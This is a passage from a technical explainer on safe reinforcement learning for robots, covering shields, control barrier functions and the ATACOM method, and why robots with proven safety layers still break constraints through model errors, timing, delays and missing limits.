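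The researchers also tried giving the unshielded arm a large penalty for collisions and letting it choose actions more often, but neither improved its training. The experiments used a single recorded movement, so they don't show how well the arm would learn around people who behave differently. The safety proof doesn't depend on that recording, but it requires people to stay below the assumed speed.

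### Reducing the number of emergency stops

Frequent emergency stops are uncomfortable for people nearby, strain the robot and waste time. One way to reduce them is to deduct points each time the shield intervenes. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the size of this penalty is hard to get right. In one simulated task, a penalty of 0.01 didn't change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its performance suffered.

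One proposal is to check the policy's entire action in advance. The shield normally has to verify only the next short piece of motion plus a stop. The additional check covers all motion until the policy's next decision, plus a stop at the end. If this longer motion could trigger an intervention, the system changes the action before the robot starts moving.

One version, called *proactive replacement*, tries random alternatives until one passes the check, or falls back on a neutral action if none does. The other, *proactive projection*, looks for a nearby target that the robot can reach without risking a collision. The original shield keeps running in both versions, so a poor replacement can cause an emergency stop but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

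The longer check is also more cautious. With the timings from 2022, an action lasts 0.2 seconds and a stop takes about as long, so a person's hand could move 80 centimetres before the robot stops, compared with 40 during the action alone. The system will therefore sometimes change an action that would have been harmless.

Thumm and colleagues report no safety violations and few interventions for their approach, which they tested on simulated navigation tasks and a task shared with a person. They also demonstrated it on a physical robot arm with six joints near people. This version of the shield allows for disturbances and time delays, which makes its guarantee more relevant to real hardware.

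### Shields that learn their model

If nobody can supply a model, the shield has to learn one from data, and its guarantee gets weaker.

Heck and colleagues describe *dynamic shields*, which build an approximate model of the environment while the policy trains. These shields can't guarantee safety early in training, because they can't block dangers missing from the model. In the six-cell grid, for example, a shield that had never recorded the opponent entering cell 2 could treat the dead end as safe.

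*Latent shields* use a neural network that compresses observations, such as camera images, into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. Brorholt and colleagues cite a shield that estimates risk by simulating possible futures with such a network. This shield has no worst-case guarantee, because a limited number of simulations can miss a rare accident and the network's predictions may be wrong.

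*Adaptive shields* change as more data comes in. Brorholt and colleagues' shield starts with a list of the states that each action can lead to, but has to learn the probabilities. It estimates a range for each probability and narrows it as the agent collects data. If an action's risk is estimated to be between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action because the risk could be 30%, while an optimistic one allows it because the risk could be 10%.

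The cautious version can get stuck because when it blocks an action for lack of data, the agent can't collect the data that would show the action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield for 5% of its decisions during training and take a random action. This gives up any strict guarantee during training, and the finished policy has no firm guarantee either. One of their methods for estimating the ranges comes with a statistical guarantee, in this case a 90% probability that all the ranges are correct, but their default method does not.

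In a task in which the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and about 4% with the adaptive one. A shield that knew the true probabilities had a similar rate, 4.5%, but the agent earned more than twice as much reward with it as with the adaptive shield. But in a task about avoiding another aircraft, the final policy with the adaptive shield was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early on. The shield had more data about this route than about the alternatives, so it rated the route as safer and kept the agent on it.

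Two other shields also weaken the guarantee. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield from existing data, so the robot doesn't have to explore while the shield is still inaccurate. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and the shield ignores the risk the robot has already taken, so small risks can add up over an episode. *ProSh* (2025) tracks the remaining risk budget and is meant to enforce it throughout training without a known model. But that budget limits an expected discounted cost, so some episodes can contain serious violations even if the robot never exceeds the budget.

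## How are a robot's continuous motions kept inside their limits?

A shield for a robot arm either allows the next piece of motion or makes the arm brake. A barrier filter can also slow the robot slightly, or let it slide along a wall instead of driving into it.

### The barrier condition

A barrier filter needs a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge, and negative outside it. For a constraint k(s) ≤ 0, the obvious choice is h = −k. For the cart, h is then the distance x to the wall.

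The filter limits how fast h can fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α, the gain, is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If some available command satisfies this condition in every state, h is a *control barrier function*. Far from the limit, h is large, so the robot may approach the limit quickly. At the limit, αh is zero, so h may not fall any further. If the robot always approaches the limit as fast as the condition allows, h follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which gets closer to zero without reaching it.

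Suppose the cart's command u directly sets its speed towards the wall. Then ḣ = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αx. With a gain of 2 per second, a cart 0.1 metres from the wall may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. At that distance, the filter cuts a request for 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s, but doesn't change requests for less than 0.2 m/s or requests to back away. If the policy keeps requesting 0.5 m/s, the cart slows down continuously and is still 1.4 centimetres from the wall a second later.

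The gain determines how early the filter intervenes. With a gain of 2, it starts to slow a cart travelling at 0.5 m/s when the cart is 25 centimetres from the wall. With a gain of 10, it starts at 5 centimetres, which gives the policy more freedom but leaves less room for error.

Very high gains fail because a computer can't update the command continuously. At 50 commands a second, the cart holds each speed for 0.02 seconds. With a gain of 2, it covers at most 4% of the remaining distance in that time. With a gain of 60, a cart 0.1 metres from the wall could drive at 6 m/s and would hit the wall before the next command. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that the continuous condition still works for a speed-controlled robot that moves in discrete steps, apart from an error that depends on how strongly h curves and disappears as the steps get shorter.

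### The nearest permitted command

Most robots have several motors and several limits. The usual barrier filter therefore solves a small optimisation problem before each command:

minimise |u − u_policy|² over u, subject to ∇h(s)·(f(s) + G(s)u) ≥ −αh(s)

Here f describes how the state changes without any command, for example because of gravity, and G describes how commands change it. ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and the left side of the condition is ḣ written out. The program minimises a squared distance under linear conditions, which makes it a *quadratic program*, and computers can solve small ones very quickly. Each additional limit adds one condition.

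For a cart that can also drive sideways, we can plot every possible command as a point, with speed towards the wall on one axis and speed along the wall on the other. Each limit is a straight line through the plot, with the permitted points on one side. The program picks the permitted point nearest to the policy's output. If the policy outputs 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it, the program reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and keeps the speed along it at 0.3 m/s.

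If there is only one limit, a formula gives the answer directly. Yang and colleagues use it for robots whose velocity v the policy sets. With a = ∇h and b = −αh, the filter leaves v unchanged if a·v ≥ b, and otherwise replaces it with

v + (b − a·v)a / |a|²

In the example, a is (−1, 0) and b is −0.2. The requested velocity gives a·v = −0.5, which is 0.3 below b, so the formula reduces the speed towards the wall by 0.3 m/s.

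Limits can contradict each other. Suppose the cart is 0.1 metres from the wall and a person 0.1 metres behind the cart is walking towards it at 0.8 m/s. The condition for the wall allows the cart to drive forwards at no more than 0.2 m/s, but the same condition for the person requires it to drive forwards at 0.6 m/s or more. No command satisfies both, so the program is *infeasible*, meaning that it has no solution.

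### When the motors set acceleration

Real motors produce forces, so they can change a robot's speed only gradually. This causes a problem for limits on position. If the cart's command sets its acceleration, the distance shrinks at the cart's current speed, which no command can change instantly. The barrier condition then doesn't contain the command, so the program has nothing to adjust.

The solution is to limit a combination of distance and speed. For example, the filter can require the cart's approach speed to stay below a fixed multiple of its distance from the wall. The filter can enforce this limit because the combined quantity's rate of change depends on acceleration. Liu and colleagues convert their position limits this way.

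A closely related method applies the condition to the second derivative of h. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use it for robot joints. At its least cautious setting, their condition for a joint at angle q with an upper limit q₊ is

q̈ ≤ −p q̇ + (p²/4)(q₊ − q)

Here q̇ is the joint's speed, q̈ its acceleration and p a gain. The faster the joint moves towards its limit, the less it may accelerate, and near the limit it has to brake. The same formula works for the cart, with its distance from the wall in place of q₊ − q.

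Suppose p is 10 and the policy always requests a constant speed. At 1 m/s, the filter starts braking 0.4 metres from the wall and gradually increases the braking to about 1.8 m/s², within the brakes' limit of 2.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, it starts at 0.8 metres, exactly the distance the cart needs to stop under full braking. But it brakes gently at first, so almost immediately the cart can no longer stop in time. The filter later requests up to 3.7 m/s², which the brakes can't provide, and the cart hits the wall. With p = 5 at the same speed, the filter would have started braking at 1.6 metres and never needed more than about 1.8 m/s².

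Adding the brakes' maximum force to the program wouldn't fix this, because the program would become infeasible about 0.07 seconds after the cart could no longer stay within its limit. The engineer has to choose h and its gains so that the robot can always meet the condition with the force it has. Liu and colleagues describe doing this in general as an open problem.

### How ATACOM builds limits into the action

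A barrier filter corrects the policy's command afterwards. ATACOM, the safety layer behind the directional constraints described earlier, gives the policy a set of actions that already respect the limits. Liu and colleagues start by rewriting the constraint k(s) ≤ 0 as

k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The *slack variable* μ measures how much room is left, which for the cart is the distance from the wall. The combinations of s and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface, which the researchers call the *constraint manifold*. The robot satisfies its constraint as long as it stays on this surface and μ doesn't become negative.

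To stay on the surface, k + μ must not change, so

k̇ + μ̇ = 0

ATACOM controls μ with an artificial command w, using the equation μ̇ = a(μ)w. The function a(μ) is zero when μ is zero and rises with μ, such as βμ with β > 0. The same w therefore changes μ more slowly as μ shrinks. Liu and colleagues prove that, as a result, μ can't reach zero in finite time if w is bounded.

For the speed-controlled cart, k = −x, so k̇ is the approach speed u. The equation becomes

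u + a(μ)w = 0

This is one equation with two unknowns, so all its solutions lie along a single direction, in which u changes by a(μ) for every −1 that w changes. That direction is *tangent* to the surface, meaning that it runs along it. The policy chooses only a number z, which says how far to move in this direction. After scaling the direction to length 1, we get

u = z × a(μ) / √(1 + a(μ)²)

The fraction is close to 1 far from the wall, where the cart moves at nearly the velocity the policy outputs, and approaches zero as the cart nears the wall. The table compares this with the barrier filter for a policy output of 0.5 m/s, a(μ) = 2μ and a barrier gain of 2.

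| Distance from wall | Barrier filter | ATACOM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

A robot with several motors and limits has several tangent directions, and the policy chooses one number for each. The full formula is

(u, w) = Bz − J⁺ψ − λJ⁺(k + μ)

The columns of B are the tangent directions. J describes how u and w affect k + μ, and J⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest command that produces a given change. ψ is the change in k that happens without any command, for example because an obstacle is moving, and the middle term cancels this change. The last term, with a positive gain λ, returns the robot to the surface if a disturbance pushes it off.

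Liu and colleagues make two changes that make the method easier to use. First, they cancel ψ only when it pushes the robot towards a limit. Without this change, a simulated robot followed an obstacle that was moving away, because the formula counteracted the growing distance between them. Second, they rotate the tangent directions to line up with the robot's original commands. Standard methods for computing these directions can flip them between neighbouring states, so the same z might move the robot right in one state and left in the next.

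The researchers tested different versions of a(μ) on a simulated robot that had to go around a circular obstacle. They ran training 25 times with each version, and the robot never hit the obstacle. A steeper a(μ) changed the policy's commands less and improved learning, but it needs more frequent commands, for the same reason that a high barrier gain does. Only the gentlest version made the robot too cautious to reach its target in time.

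### Computation, gradients and conflicting limits

A quadratic program usually needs a solver that improves its answer over several rounds, while ATACOM needs only a matrix decomposition and some multiplication. Liu and colleagues estimate that ATACOM saves only about 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run, because the learning algorithm does most of the computing. Quadratic programs are also fast enough for real robots. Muraccioli and colleagues' filter, which uses one, takes about 0.35 milliseconds per command on a humanoid with 19 joints, including all its other calculations.

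Gradients may matter more, because some learning algorithms need to know how a small change in the policy's request would change the command that the robot executes. ATACOM's formula gives this gradient directly, while a quadratic program needs a special solver to calculate it, which takes longer. Even an exact gradient can be uninformative. If the barrier filter cuts requests for 0.5 m/s and 0.51 m/s to the same 0.2 m/s, the gradient is zero. With ATACOM, the cart at 0.1 metres still speeds up by about 0.2 m/s for every extra 1 m/s that the policy requests.

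Liao, Yu and Yang (2026) found some evidence that this affects learning. In *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, they limit how far each joint's target can move between commands. Their method uses a smooth formula to convert any policy output into a permitted change, and they compared it with a quadratic program that corrects the output afterwards. Across four simulated robots and two learning algorithms, the smooth formula earned more reward in all eight comparisons, from 8% more to almost four times as much. But gradients don't explain the whole gap, because in the quadratic-program version, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward also didn't take the corrections into account.

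The methods also differ when no command satisfies every limit. A plain quadratic program then has no solution, while ATACOM returns a least-squares compromise, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage. Suppose the cart is already at its minimum distance from the wall ahead, and a person walking toward it from behind at 0.8 m/s has also reached the minimum distance. The wall limit requires a forward speed of at most 0, and the limit for the person requires at least 0.8 m/s. ATACOM returns 0.4 m/s, which violates both limits equally. An engineer would probably rather let the cart hit the wall than the person, so the compromise is useful only if the limits matter equally or the engineer weights them.

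The barrier filter also avoids slowing motion away from a limit, a problem in the original ATACOM that Magliano and colleagues' directional constraints fix. If the cart is 0.1 metres from the wall and the policy commands it to back away at 0.5 m/s, the original ATACOM reduces the speed to 0.1 m/s, while the barrier filter leaves it unchanged.

### The quadrotor comparison

Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with the quadratic program on a simulated Crazyflie drone that had to follow a target along a figure of eight without hitting the surrounding walls. They ran the quadratic program with two solvers, one of which could calculate gradients, and repeated the experiment with random disturbances to the drone's motion. The results, which are reported only as a plot, show that ATACOM kept a larger share of training episodes safe and coped better with the disturbances.

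The researchers explain this by saying that the program "only modifies the desired action after a violation occurs". If "violation" means breaking the constraint, the claim is wrong for barrier programs in general. In the worked example, the program starts slowing the cart 25 centimetres before the wall.

Muraccioli and colleagues tested a filter on a physical Kinova arm with seven joints. They used an existing policy that had been trained without safety limits to move the arm's hand to a target. They started the arm in a posture that the policy hadn't trained with. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit, which triggered an automatic shutdown. With the filter, the joint approached its limit but never crossed it.

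The claim is easier to defend if "violation" means breaking the barrier condition. The program changes a request only if it would break that condition, and then just enough to comply. The robot therefore often moves exactly as fast as the condition allows, with no margin for disturbances. ATACOM starts to weaken commands earlier, as the cart table shows, which could explain why the drone coped better with disturbances with ATACOM.

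But an engineer can tune either method to be the more cautious one. With a gain of 1 instead of 2, the barrier filter would also limit the cart to 0.1 m/s at 0.1 metres. With a(μ) = 10μ, ATACOM would allow 0.35 m/s at that distance, more than the original barrier filter. The comparison tested two particular designs on one simulated drone, so it doesn't establish that one method is safer in general.

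### Filtering an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues' filter works with accelerations because most of a robot's physical limits depend on them. The policy requests a torque, or turning force, for each joint. The filter then searches for joint accelerations that respect limits on torque, joint speed, joint angle and the distance between body parts, and uses a model of the robot to convert those accelerations back into torques.

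The researchers tried two definitions of the "nearest" permitted command. One keeps the torques as close as possible to those the policy requested, and the other does the same for the resulting accelerations. The second relies more heavily on the model of the robot. On the humanoid, it changed the requested torques by 12.4 newton-metres on average, compared with 2.6 for the first.

On the Kinova arm, the policy issued 100 commands a second and the filter ran 1,000 times a second. To check whether the filter interfered when it wasn't needed, the researchers first had the arm move back and forth ten times between two targets 20 centimetres apart. The filter made no measurable difference to the arm's path.

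The Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, was harder to control. The mass in the manufacturer's model was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of the robot's weight. The researchers corrected much of this error by hand. The filter also estimates the torque that its model leaves out, whether from ground contact or model errors, and includes it in its predictions.

The humanoid's walking policy had already trained with a safety method that ends episodes at random when the robot breaks a limit. The researchers recorded the following violations per second on the physical robot, in runs of about a minute:

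| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, nearest torque | Filter, nearest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Collision between body parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the torque version, but almost all of the drop was in torque-limit violations, which a filter can prevent without a barrier function by capping the torque. The joint speed limits are a better test of the barrier conditions. Speed violations fell by about a quarter in one version and rose by about a quarter in the other. The policy hadn't trained with speed limits, so nothing in its training discouraged it from exceeding them.

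In simulation, the same filter prevented every violation. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest that on the real robot, the estimate of unexplained torque lags when a foot hits the ground. They prove that a bounded error in the predicted acceleration causes only a bounded violation. For example, if a joint's real acceleration differs from the prediction by up to 10 rad/s² and the gain is 20 per second, the joint can exceed its speed limit by up to 0.5 rad/s.

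A filter also protects only against the dangers that its limits describe. In another simulated test, the humanoid received commands to walk very fast. Without a filter, runs lasted a median of 2.6 seconds, and 84% ended because a joint exceeded its limits and 16% because body parts got too close together. With the filter, which had no limit for loss of balance, every run ended in a fall after about 3 seconds.

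On uneven ground, the program had no solution about 5% of the time in the torque version and 11% in the acceleration version. When this happened, the researchers tried either making the motors resist all movement until the program had a solution again or returning control to the policy with a cap on its torque. Neither significantly changed how long the robot stayed up. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid that stops mid-step may fall, so it has no equally simple fallback. The researchers suggest ranking the limits in future versions so that the filter would break a speed limit before it allowed a collision.

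### Limiting energy when contact is necessary

A robot that has to touch people can't keep a minimum distance from them. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a UR3e robot arm to pick small objects, such as screws, from a person's palm. They wanted the force on the hand to stay below 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram object.

They first built this goal into the reward. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52% of episodes. Rewarding low forces as well reduced this to 13%. With a stronger reward for low forces, and added terms for smooth movement and a slower final approach, the share fell to 0.2%.

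For the physical arm, the researchers added a barrier filter that limits kinetic energy:

h = 0.30 joules − ½mv²

The moving mass m is 0.93 kilograms, so h is positive when the hand moves slower than about 0.8 m/s. If the policy requests 1.2 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.8 m/s and keeps the direction.

This energy limit doesn't by itself guarantee a force below 50 newtons, although Mulkana and colleagues argue that it does. The average force during an impact is the energy divided by the distance the hand travels while stopping. If the hand has 0.30 joules of energy, the average force is 50 newtons when it stops over 6 millimetres and 100 newtons when it stops over 3. The force therefore also depends on how much the person's palm gives way, and the motors can keep pushing after contact.

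The measured forces are better evidence. Twelve people each held five objects in two positions, three times per combination, for a total of 360 handovers. A sensor at the robot's wrist recorded peak forces below 10 newtons in every trial. Most were below 3 newtons, and 95% were below 7. Forces were higher with cylinders and screws than with cubes.

These results show that the complete system was gentle, but not how much the filter contributed. The researchers didn't test the policy on the physical arm without the filter, and the policy had already learned to touch hands gently in simulation. They also told participants to be careful, and some participants moved their hands slightly to help the robot. The number of participants is uncertain because the degrees of freedom in the paper's statistical tests match eight people rather than twelve.

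The arm ended within a centimetre of the target in only half of 30 separate reaching trials. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to the filter suppressing small corrections near the hand. But a limit of 0.8 m/s should rarely affect such small movements, so their other explanation, the sim-to-real gap, seems more likely.

### Policies that rely on a filter

Engineers can use a filter during training, on the finished robot, or both. Muraccioli and colleagues add theirs only after training, which lets the policy explore freely in simulation and lets them change the limits without retraining the policy. But when a robot learns on hardware, the filter has to be active during training to prevent damage.

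Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains with a filter that is later removed. In their simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some policies trained with a barrier filter, some with a reward term based on the same barrier, some with both and some with neither. Part of the reward term depends on how much the filter has to change the policy's request:

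exp(−|v_policy − v_safe|² / 0.25) − 1

The reward term is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. For example, if the filter reduces a requested speed from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s, the term is about −0.3. The reward-only version used this term without letting the filter change the robot's movement.

The researchers then tested each policy in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Reached the goal with a filter | Reached the goal without a filter |
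|---|---|---|
| No filter or barrier reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy that had trained with only the filter did worse than the policy that had trained with no safety measures. During training, it could head straight for an obstacle and the filter would steer it around, so it never collided and never learned to avoid obstacles itself. A shield that replaces unsafe actions can cause the same problem.

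Adding the barrier reward largely prevented this, because every correction now reduced the policy's reward. But the barrier reward alone worked almost as well, at 91.9% compared with 92.7% when combined with the filter, a difference small enough to be chance. With random disturbances added to the robot's motion, the gap was larger, at 87.6% compared with 91.7%. The filter's clearer benefit was that the robot avoided violations during training and learned faster.

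Yang and colleagues emphasise that their policy can work without a filter on the finished robot, but in these tests removing the filter raised the number of failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. They argue that humanoids' limited computing power and noisy sensors make a filter difficult to run. Muraccioli and colleagues' filter is fast enough to suggest that computing power may not be the main obstacle.

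A better reason to do without a filter is that the robot lacks the information the filter needs. Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to climb stairs, with a barrier based on the distance between its moving foot and the vertical face of the next step. The simulator supplied that distance during training. On the physical robot, the researchers used a camera to locate obstacles but not stairs, so the filter would not have had this distance. The trained policy instead adjusted the robot's steps using what the robot sensed of its own body. With this policy, the robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. The robot also steered around the obstacles that its camera detected, even when commanded to walk into them. These were demonstrations, and the paper doesn't give violation counts for them.

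Relying on a filter can be dangerous even if nobody plans to remove it, because the filter can fail when an obstacle drops out of the camera's view or the program has no feasible solution. Returning control to the policy at that point, as Muraccioli and colleagues did in some of their tests, is reasonable if the policy learned to move safely by itself. It is a poor fallback if the policy trained only with a filter, because the policy may steer straight into the obstacle the filter had kept it away from.

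## Why do learners with a safety layer still violate constraints?

A safety layer guarantees that a robot will stay safe, whatever actions the policy outputs, only if the robot starts in a safe state and the model, sensors, timing and constraints are all correct. When a robot with a proven safety layer violates a constraint, at least one of these conditions must have failed.

ATACOM, the layer that builds limits into the robot's actions, is a useful example because Liu and colleagues state most of the conditions behind their proof:

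- The equation that predicts how the robot responds to a command is exact.
- The slope of each constraint function k(s) is known and has no jumps.
- When the robot reaches several limits at once, its commands can influence each of them independently. An arm with seven joints can therefore be at no more than seven limits at a time.
- In every state the robot may get into, the motors can produce at least one safe command.
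- The layer updates its command continuously.

Two more conditions are easy to overlook. The sensors must measure the state correctly, and somebody must have written down every constraint that matters.

Some of these failures do much more harm than others. Liu and colleagues prove that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded violation. If the model's prediction of how fast the state changes is wrong by at most ω, the robot ends up past its limit by no more than

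Jω/λ

Here J is the steepest slope of k, and λ is the gain of the term that pushes the robot back towards the permitted states. Suppose the cart rolls towards the wall up to 0.05 m/s faster than its model predicts. Its constraint has a slope of 1, so with a gain of 10 per second, it can end up 5 millimetres past its limit. An engineer can allow for this by setting the limit 5 millimetres before the wall. Raising the gain to 20 would halve the error, but at 50 commands a second, a gain above 50 makes each correction overshoot, and above 100 the overshoots grow.

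This result holds only if the motors can carry out the correction, and it does not cover dangers missing from the constraints. A slightly wrong model therefore tends to cause small violations, but violations can be any size when a constraint is missing or no safe command exists.

### A wrong speed limit

Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM in simulation with a wrong model. A Kuka arm learned to hit an air hockey puck into a goal under 21 constraints: 14 on its joint angles, five on the mallet's position and two on the height of the elbow and wrist. They gave the safety layer a maximum joint speed between 50% and 150% of the true one. They trained each version five times for 3 million steps, then ran an evaluation of 1,000 episodes.

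With the correct speed limit, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of episodes. Violations were more frequent when the layer overestimated the limit and generally less frequent when it underestimated it. The paper shows the other rates only in a plot, and it is unclear whether they were measured during or after training. The text describes an evaluation after training, but the caption counts violations "throughout the training process".

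An overestimated limit is dangerous because the layer commands speeds that the joints can't reach. The low-level controller then cuts those speeds to the true maximum, which can change the direction of the movement. Suppose the shoulder lowers the mallet at 0.3 m/s while the elbow is commanded to raise it at 0.3 m/s, so the mallet should stay level. If the elbow can only raise it at 0.2 m/s, the mallet sinks at 0.1 m/s and is 2 centimetres too low after 0.2 seconds. The layer will command a correction, but part of it may go to the elbow, which is already moving as fast as it can.

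Feedback makes up for many other model errors. Liu, Günster and colleagues, who organised the Robot Air Hockey Challenge, added one fault at a time to their simulator. An inaccurate model of the arm had little effect on how often the programs succeeded, which they attribute to the controller that tracks the planned movement. However, they did not measure violations in this test. A controller can correct an error only while the motors have force and speed to spare, and they lack this when the speed limit is wrong.

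Learning probably made the incorrect limit more harmful. The arm's reward increased with the speed of the puck, which encouraged the policy to request the highest speeds the layer allowed. The incorrect limit would not have affected a hand-written program that never moved the arm at full speed. The reward also did not penalize breaking a constraint, so 3 million steps of training did little to discourage the speeds at which the layer failed.

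Underestimating the speed limit gives the robot a safety margin but reduces performance. The arm hit the puck more slowly, scored less often and earned less reward.

For some errors, neither direction is clearly safer. If the layer's model underestimates an arm's weight, the motors hold the arm up with too little force and it sinks towards the table. If the model overestimates the weight, the arm may rise and hit something above it. A *robust* layer instead uses a range of possible models and permits only commands that are safe for all of them. For example, if the cart's brakes slow it by somewhere between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s², a robust layer assumes 2.0. To be able to stop within 0.2 metres, the cart can then travel at only 0.89 m/s instead of 1 m/s, even if its brakes can slow it by 2.5 m/s².

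An adaptive layer could measure the brakes and recover most of this lost speed. But like the adaptive shields described earlier, it is least reliable at the start, when it has little data, and it can become wrong again when the brakes wear or the floor gets wet.

### Commands every 20 milliseconds

Even with the correct speed limit, the simulated arm violated a constraint in 0.1% of episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the low rate of 50 commands a second and to errors in following those commands.

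The proof allows the policy to hold each random action for a while, but the safety layer must keep recalculating the command it sends to the robot as the state changes during that time. In the experiment, the layer recalculated the command only every 20 milliseconds.

A command that is safe when the safety layer issues it may no longer be safe by the time the next command arrives. Suppose a robot's hand must stay inside a circle with a radius of 1 metre and is moving along the edge at 1 m/s. The layer directs the hand along the tangent, so it moves straight ahead while the edge curves away. If the next command comes 20 milliseconds later, the hand is by then 0.2 millimetres outside the circle. At 10 commands a second, the gap is 100 milliseconds and the hand would be 5 millimetres outside.

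An error of 0.2 millimetres would rarely matter in practice, but it counts as a violation if the condition is k(s) ≤ 0 with no tolerance. Liu and colleagues don't report how far the arm exceeded its limits in the 0.1% of episodes with violations, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether those episodes were dangerous.

Tracking error arises because ATACOM treats the speed of each joint as something it can set directly. In reality, a controller has to convert the requested speed into motor torques, and the joint takes time to reach that speed. Suppose the cart's motors close 63% of the gap between its actual and requested speed in 0.05 seconds, and the policy keeps requesting 0.5 m/s. If the barrier filter from the previous section has a gain of 2, the cart never touches the wall. With a gain of 10, the filter starts lowering the requested speed so late that the cart can't slow down in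 time, and it hits the wall at about 0.1 m/s. With this kind of lag, the filter fails whenever the gain times the lag is more than 1/4, which here means any gain above 5.

A lower gain protects against tracking error, but the robot has to slow down earlier. Engineers can also include the lag in the model by having the safety layer limit acceleration instead of speed, but it is then harder to ensure that a safe command always exists. Sending commands more often reduces the error from curved limits but leaves less time to compute each one. Going from 50 to 100 commands a second cuts the time available to the policy and the safety layer from 20 milliseconds to 10.

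### Commands that arrive late

More frequent commands don't help if each one is based on old information. Most simulators pause while the program calculates its next action, but a real robot keeps moving. The physical air hockey robots responded about 40 milliseconds after each measurement.

The competition rules required the mallet to stay within 2 centimetres of the correct height. A mallet sinking at 0.5 m/s travels that far in 40 milliseconds, so even if it was at exactly the right height when the sensors measured it, it has reached the limit by the time the robot responds. It then travels another 1.25 centimetres while stopping, if the arm can brake at 10 m/s².

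Liu, Günster and colleagues warn that such delays can make movements that are reasonable in simulation unsafe, because the competing programs hadn't trained with delays. They don't report how many violations the delay caused. They report that the extra safety layer used in the robot matches could correct only small height errors, not large vertical speeds, mainly because of the robot's physical limits.

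The system also had to handle late commands. It planned each movement 100 milliseconds ahead, with 20 milliseconds to reach the requested state and 80 milliseconds at constant speed. Normally, a new plan replaced the old one after the first 20 milliseconds. If the new plan was late, the arm continued at constant speed, which kept the movement smooth. But a mallet sinking at 0.5 m/s would drop another 4 centimetres during those 80 milliseconds. Braking whenever a command is late would be safer in this case, but it would make the movement jerky every time the computer was slightly slow.

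A safety margin can't solve the whole problem, because a 2-centimetre margin on a 2-centimetre tolerance leaves no room to move. Limiting the vertical speed works better. At 0.1 m/s, the mallet travels only 4 millimetres during the delay, but the limit also restricts how the arm can move.

The layer could instead use the commands it has already sent to predict where the arm will be in 40 milliseconds, and check that state. This works if the model of the arm is good, but it works less well for people, who can change direction without warning. If a hand can move at 2 m/s, as Thumm and Althoff assume for their shield, the robot has to allow for an extra 8 centimetres of hand movement during the delay.

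The organisers also mounted the mallet on a rod with a gas spring and gave it a foam core that could compress by a couple of centimetres. The mallet could still be at the wrong height, but it was less likely to damage the table or the arm.

### Obstacles that leave no safe command

Liu and colleagues also tested ATACOM on a simulated robot that had to reach a target on a flat surface while avoiding moving obstacles. A simple formula, rather than a learned policy, calculated the requested velocity towards the target, and the safety layer alone had to avoid the obstacles.

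The researchers compared three versions of the layer. The first received the exact velocity of every obstacle. The second estimated velocities from the change between noisy position measurements, and the third treated the obstacles as if they were standing still. In some tests the obstacles moved in circles, and in others they moved randomly. The table shows the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot succeeded with ten obstacles:

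| Top speed of obstacles, compared with the robot | Movement | Exact velocity | Estimated velocity | Velocity ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Circles | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 50% | Random | 100% | 93% | 51% |
| 100% | Circles | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 100% | Random | 98% | 83% | 45% |
| 150% | Circles | 87% | 58% | 24% |
| 150% | Random | 96% | 80% | 46% |

An episode counted as a success if the robot reached its target in time without a collision. Failures therefore include timeouts, which the paper doesn't count separately. With the fastest circling obstacles, for example, the collision rate with exact velocities was at most 13%.

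In the first two rows, the layer worked as intended. The robot was twice as fast as the obstacles, and when it knew their velocities exactly, its success rate rounded to 100%. Removing the velocity information alone made it fail in almost half of the episodes.

The earlier example shows why velocities matter so much. A person is 0.1 metres from the cart and walking towards it at 0.8 m/s. The barrier filter makes the cart move away at 0.6 m/s or faster, but if it treated the person as stationary, it would let the cart drive towards them at 0.2 m/s.

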